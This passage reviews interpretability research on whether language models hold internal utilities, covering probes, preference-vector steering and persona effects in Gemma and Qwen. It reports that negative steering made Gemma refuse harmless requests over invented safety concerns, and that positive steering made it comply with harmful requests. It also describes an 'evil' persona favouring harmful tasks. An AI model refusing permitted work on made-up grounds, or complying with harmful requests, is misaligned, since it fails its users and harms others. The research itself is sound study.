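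How researchers handle position bias also affects the size of the utilities. GPT-4o picked whichever option came first when choosing between $3,000 and a car. But it picked $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models pick by position to express indifference, and they show that averaging the two orders improves the fit. The same answers could come from a real preference that is weaker than the position bias. Suppose a model's log-odds favour the car by 1, and coming first adds 3 to either option. The model picks the car 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which the logistic rule would translate into a gap of 0.2 instead of 1.

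### Coherent choices without a stored utility

Even perfectly coherent choices would not show that a model computes a utility for each option. Suppose a chatbot compares two answers feature by feature. It gives A an advantage of 3 for accuracy and a disadvantage of 1 for length, then picks A because the total is positive, without calculating a score for either answer. Scoring each answer separately and subtracting would give the same total, so the chatbot's choices fit a single latent reward equally well either way.

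*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* suggests that a coherent ranking may also have little influence outside the comparisons, since the incentives it tested failed to improve the models' work. The models were able to do better, since judges preferred the result 77% of the time when the researchers simply urged the models to try hard.

Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to look for utilities inside the models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights chosen to predict some quantity, in this case an outcome's fitted utility. They recorded the activations while a model read a single outcome, with nothing to compare it to. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did, so the activations already contained information about the model's preferences. But activations also record what a text is about, and anyone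 could guess from the descriptions that a model would prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The probe may calculate a utility from the content of the description even if the model never does.

### Predicting choices between tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe had found something that the model uses. They studied two models with public parameters, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, using 6,000 tasks that included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They had each model choose which of two tasks to complete, then fitted a utility to each task from these choices.

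Next, they gave the model one task at a time, recorded its activations at the end of the request, and trained a probe on 4,000 tasks:

predicted utility = w·x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The weights also define a direction, because adding a positive multiple of w to the activations raises the predicted utility. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector.

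On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

These correlations are weak evidence of an internal reward, because the researchers trained the probe to reproduce the model's choices using any information in the activations. If a model avoids harmful requests, a probe that only detects harm will predict many of its choices. As a check, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on the output of a separate program that summarises a text's content as a list of numbers. This probe predicted the utilities less accurately, especially on new topics, so the model's activations contained useful information that the summary lacked.

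As another check, the researchers removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe predicted choices almost as well as the original on familiar topics but much worse on new ones. Many directions in the activations can therefore give a high correlation with choices on familiar topics, so performance on new topics is the more informative test.

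### Changing the preference while keeping the task

If the probe detects how much the model values a task, its output should change when the model's preferences do, even if the task stays the same. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" and measured the effect on tasks about cheese. Changes in the probe's output correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices.

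The probe might only have detected a match between the instruction and the task. To make this explanation less likely, the researchers created conflicts, such as telling a model that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, then giving it a mathematics problem about cheese. The instruction didn't specify how to weigh the two, but the probe's output still correlated with the model's choices at 0.88. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to give the model an interest or an aversion. Among 50 tasks, the probe's output usually changed most for the one that matched the sentence.

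One test used a prompt describing an "evil" persona who enjoys other people's suffering. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added an answer that fulfilled each request, and applied the probe at the end of the answer. Without a persona prompt, Gemma behaves as a helpful assistant, and the probe's output was on average 4.5 lower for the harmful requests than for the harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it was 1.2 higher. A prompt describing an AI that believes it has feelings narrowed the gap seen without a persona prompt but did not reverse it.

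The gap for the probe trained on text summaries moved in the same direction, from −3.2 to −1.0, so the wording of the conversation may explain part of the change. That gap did not reverse, though, which suggests that Gemma's activations also reflected the persona's preferences. The result is limited, since a clear reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the answer. At the end of the request, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank without changing sign.

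### Changing the activations

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the preference vector could cause choices by steering the model. They added a multiple of the vector to the activations for one task and subtracted the same amount from those for the other. In Gemma, they steered at layer 23, with a strength of up to 6% of the activations' usual size. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% under the strongest steering against it to 99% under the strongest steering towards it. Steering with a random direction at the same strength had no effect.

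This is much stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the activations and the choices changed as a result. They chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large effect. Steering also affected behaviour outside the comparisons. Steering in the positive direction raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while steering in the negative direction made it refuse some harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns.

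The same method barely affected Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. Steering changed the probability of choosing a task by at most about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, but steering up to 40 times as strongly did not produce an effect like Gemma's.

Gilg and colleagues also deleted the preference vector from Gemma's activations. About 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, whereas deleting a random direction changed up to a quarter of them. Gemma evidently has other ways to reach the same choices. The steering experiment therefore shows that activity along this direction can determine a choice, but not that Gemma normally depends on it.

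### One model with several personas

The persona results suggest that a model may not have a single internal reward. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character, and fitted separate utilities to each persona's choices. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, so a reward inferred from the assistant's choices would predict the evil persona's choices slightly worse than chance.

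The personas nevertheless seem to share some internal mechanisms. When the researchers applied the probe trained on the assistant to Gemma's activations under the evil persona, the probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at 0.24, which is low but much better than −0.15. Every probe trained on one persona showed this kind of improvement when applied to another. Steering with the assistant's vector also moved the personas' choices from about 5% to 95% on average.

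Still, the sharing was far from complete. When a probe trained on one of the six personas was applied to another, its predictions correlated more strongly with the first persona's utilities (0.67 on average) than with the second's (0.43).

Gilg and colleagues considered two other interpretations:

- **The vector represents obedience to the persona prompt.** If so, strengthening it should make the evil persona choose harmful tasks. But when they applied it to a helpful task, the evil persona chose the helpful task.
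- **The same assistant lies beneath every persona.** If so, the probes' errors should resemble the assistant's preferences more than anyone else's. They resembled the mathematician's slightly more, and several other personas' about as much.

They acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on instructions or on how prominent a task is in the prompt. But prominence alone would not easily explain why negative steering produced invented safety concerns.

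Personas created by further training gave mixed results. A probe trained on the standard version of a small Llama model also worked on all eleven versions that other researchers had trained to have different characters. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, probes hardly transferred between the sadist and the original, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. The sharing across personas found in Gemma may therefore depend on the model's size, or on using prompts rather than training to create them.

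A single reward function could still describe all the personas if it took the persona as an input, just as one mechanism could lead Thoma to choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. But an investigator who has studied only the default assistant knows the function for just one value of that input. Evidence from Gemma suggests the preference vector represents something like "good by the current persona's standards". For instance, pushing along the vector made the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the default assistant was.

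### A value for each option or only a comparison

The latent-reward model assigns a number to each option separately, but a chooser might instead judge which option is better only by comparing them. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tried to distinguish these possibilities, using human raters' preferences rather than the model's own. The study used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that runs the same layers four times for each token. Kirin recorded the model's activations as it processed pairs of replies, then trained probes to identify the reply that a person had preferred.

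The paper's first version reported very accurate results and concluded that the model stored preference mainly as a comparison. Kirin's third version, from November 2026, withdraws that evidence.

| Method | First reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear network given both replies | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between replies | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe labelling one reply at a time | 21.8% | 54.9% |

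The nonlinear network had learned to favour the first reply, and the original test always put the preferred reply first. Reversing the order in a rerun reduced the network's accuracy from 94.9% to 19.2%, so Kirin now scores every pair in both orders. For the linear probes, data from the same pair appeared in both the training and test sets, so Kirin now keeps each pair entirely in one set.

A third control corrected an error in the second version. The software had shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, the only part where the two replies differ. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and they counted as mistakes. Keeping the end of each conversation raised the linear probe's accuracy by four to five percentage points. The corrected accuracy is modest but better than always picking the longer reply, which is right about 52% of the time.

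Even a perfect linear probe could not have settled the question. If h_A and h_B are the activations for the two replies, then

w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B

A linear probe on the difference is therefore the same as one that scores each reply and subtracts. Kirin instead compared two small nonlinear networks, one that scored the replies separately and one that could use both together. The first was right 64.9% of the time and the second 65.6%. The gap of 0.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.0 to 1.4, which left the question unresolved under a rule Kirin had set in advance.

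A more basic limitation of this comparison is that Ouro processed each reply in a separate run and never had to choose between them. The experiment tests whether an outside network does better when given both sets of activations, but it can't show how a model compares two options in the same prompt.

Gilg and colleagues' results are more informative here because their probe predicted choices from activations recorded while Gemma read one task alone. Steering only one of the two tasks also had about half the effect of steering both. These results suggest that the model forms some kind of value for each task before it chooses.

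They also found signs that a later stage stores the result of the comparison. They copied Gemma's activations at the end of one prompt into another prompt with the same tasks in the opposite order. In a test with 200 prompts, this reversed the choice about 84% of the time. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, it reversed the choice 31% of the time. The copied activations seem to contain both the preferred task and its position. Copying worked best in layers 28 to 34, after the layers where steering was most effective. This fits a process in which Gemma computes a value for each task and then compares them.

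*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* provides further evidence that models can attach a value to an option and use it later. The researchers had models write about two meaningless "zones", then ran the same text through them again while adding an internal pattern associated with positive or negative feelings during the passages about one zone. They stopped adding the pattern before asking the model to choose a zone. In five of seven models, a more positive pattern made the model more likely to choose that zone, even though the visible text was identical.

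The effect was about as large when the model predicted the choice of someone who had visited neither zone. This suggests that the model had stored a fact about how good the zone was rather than a record of its own experience there. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions, although Gilg and colleagues had steered it successfully. The choice of layer may explain the difference, since the zone experiment changed layer 31, while Gilg and colleagues found that steering worked best between layers 17 and 26.

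### Values that the model represents but does not use

A model can also contain accurate information about which action is better and still choose the worse one. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on finding a path through a grid and on shopping in a simulated online store. The researchers trained probes to identify the better action, which they judged by the distance to the goal or by how well later attempts turned out. In 34% to 58% of the grid positions they tested, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. For shopping, the range was 40% to 44%.

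The mismatch shows that a probe can extract a useful value that has little influence on the choice. It doesn't show that the models acted against their own preferences, because the researchers defined these values themselves. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects, much as in Qwen.

This may be partly because the best direction for reading a value is not always the best one for changing it. Suppose one activation equals the value plus some unrelated noise, and another equals the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. But a rise in the value would raise only the first activation, while steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second.

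Luo and colleagues therefore measured how the activations changed when the value of an action changed, and steered along that direction instead. This influenced the models' choices more consistently, especially in later layers. So failing to steer a model with a probe, as in Qwen, is weak evidence that the model has no usable representation of value.

Changing a model's behavior by intervening on a direction can still leave it unclear what the direction represents. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a direction that reflects whether a model is on the right track. Increasing activity along it made models persist with their current approach, and decreasing it made them backtrack. Training a model to prefer a word such as "grapefruit" also raised that word's value along this direction. Confidence and preference may therefore overlap inside language models.

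The same doubt applies to the preference vector, which also distinguished true statements from false ones. The average probe outputs for the two differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. Researchers could separate confidence from preference by using tasks that a model does well but tends to avoid. Alphabetical sorting might be suitable, since it was one of the tedious tasks that models preferred to keep short in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.
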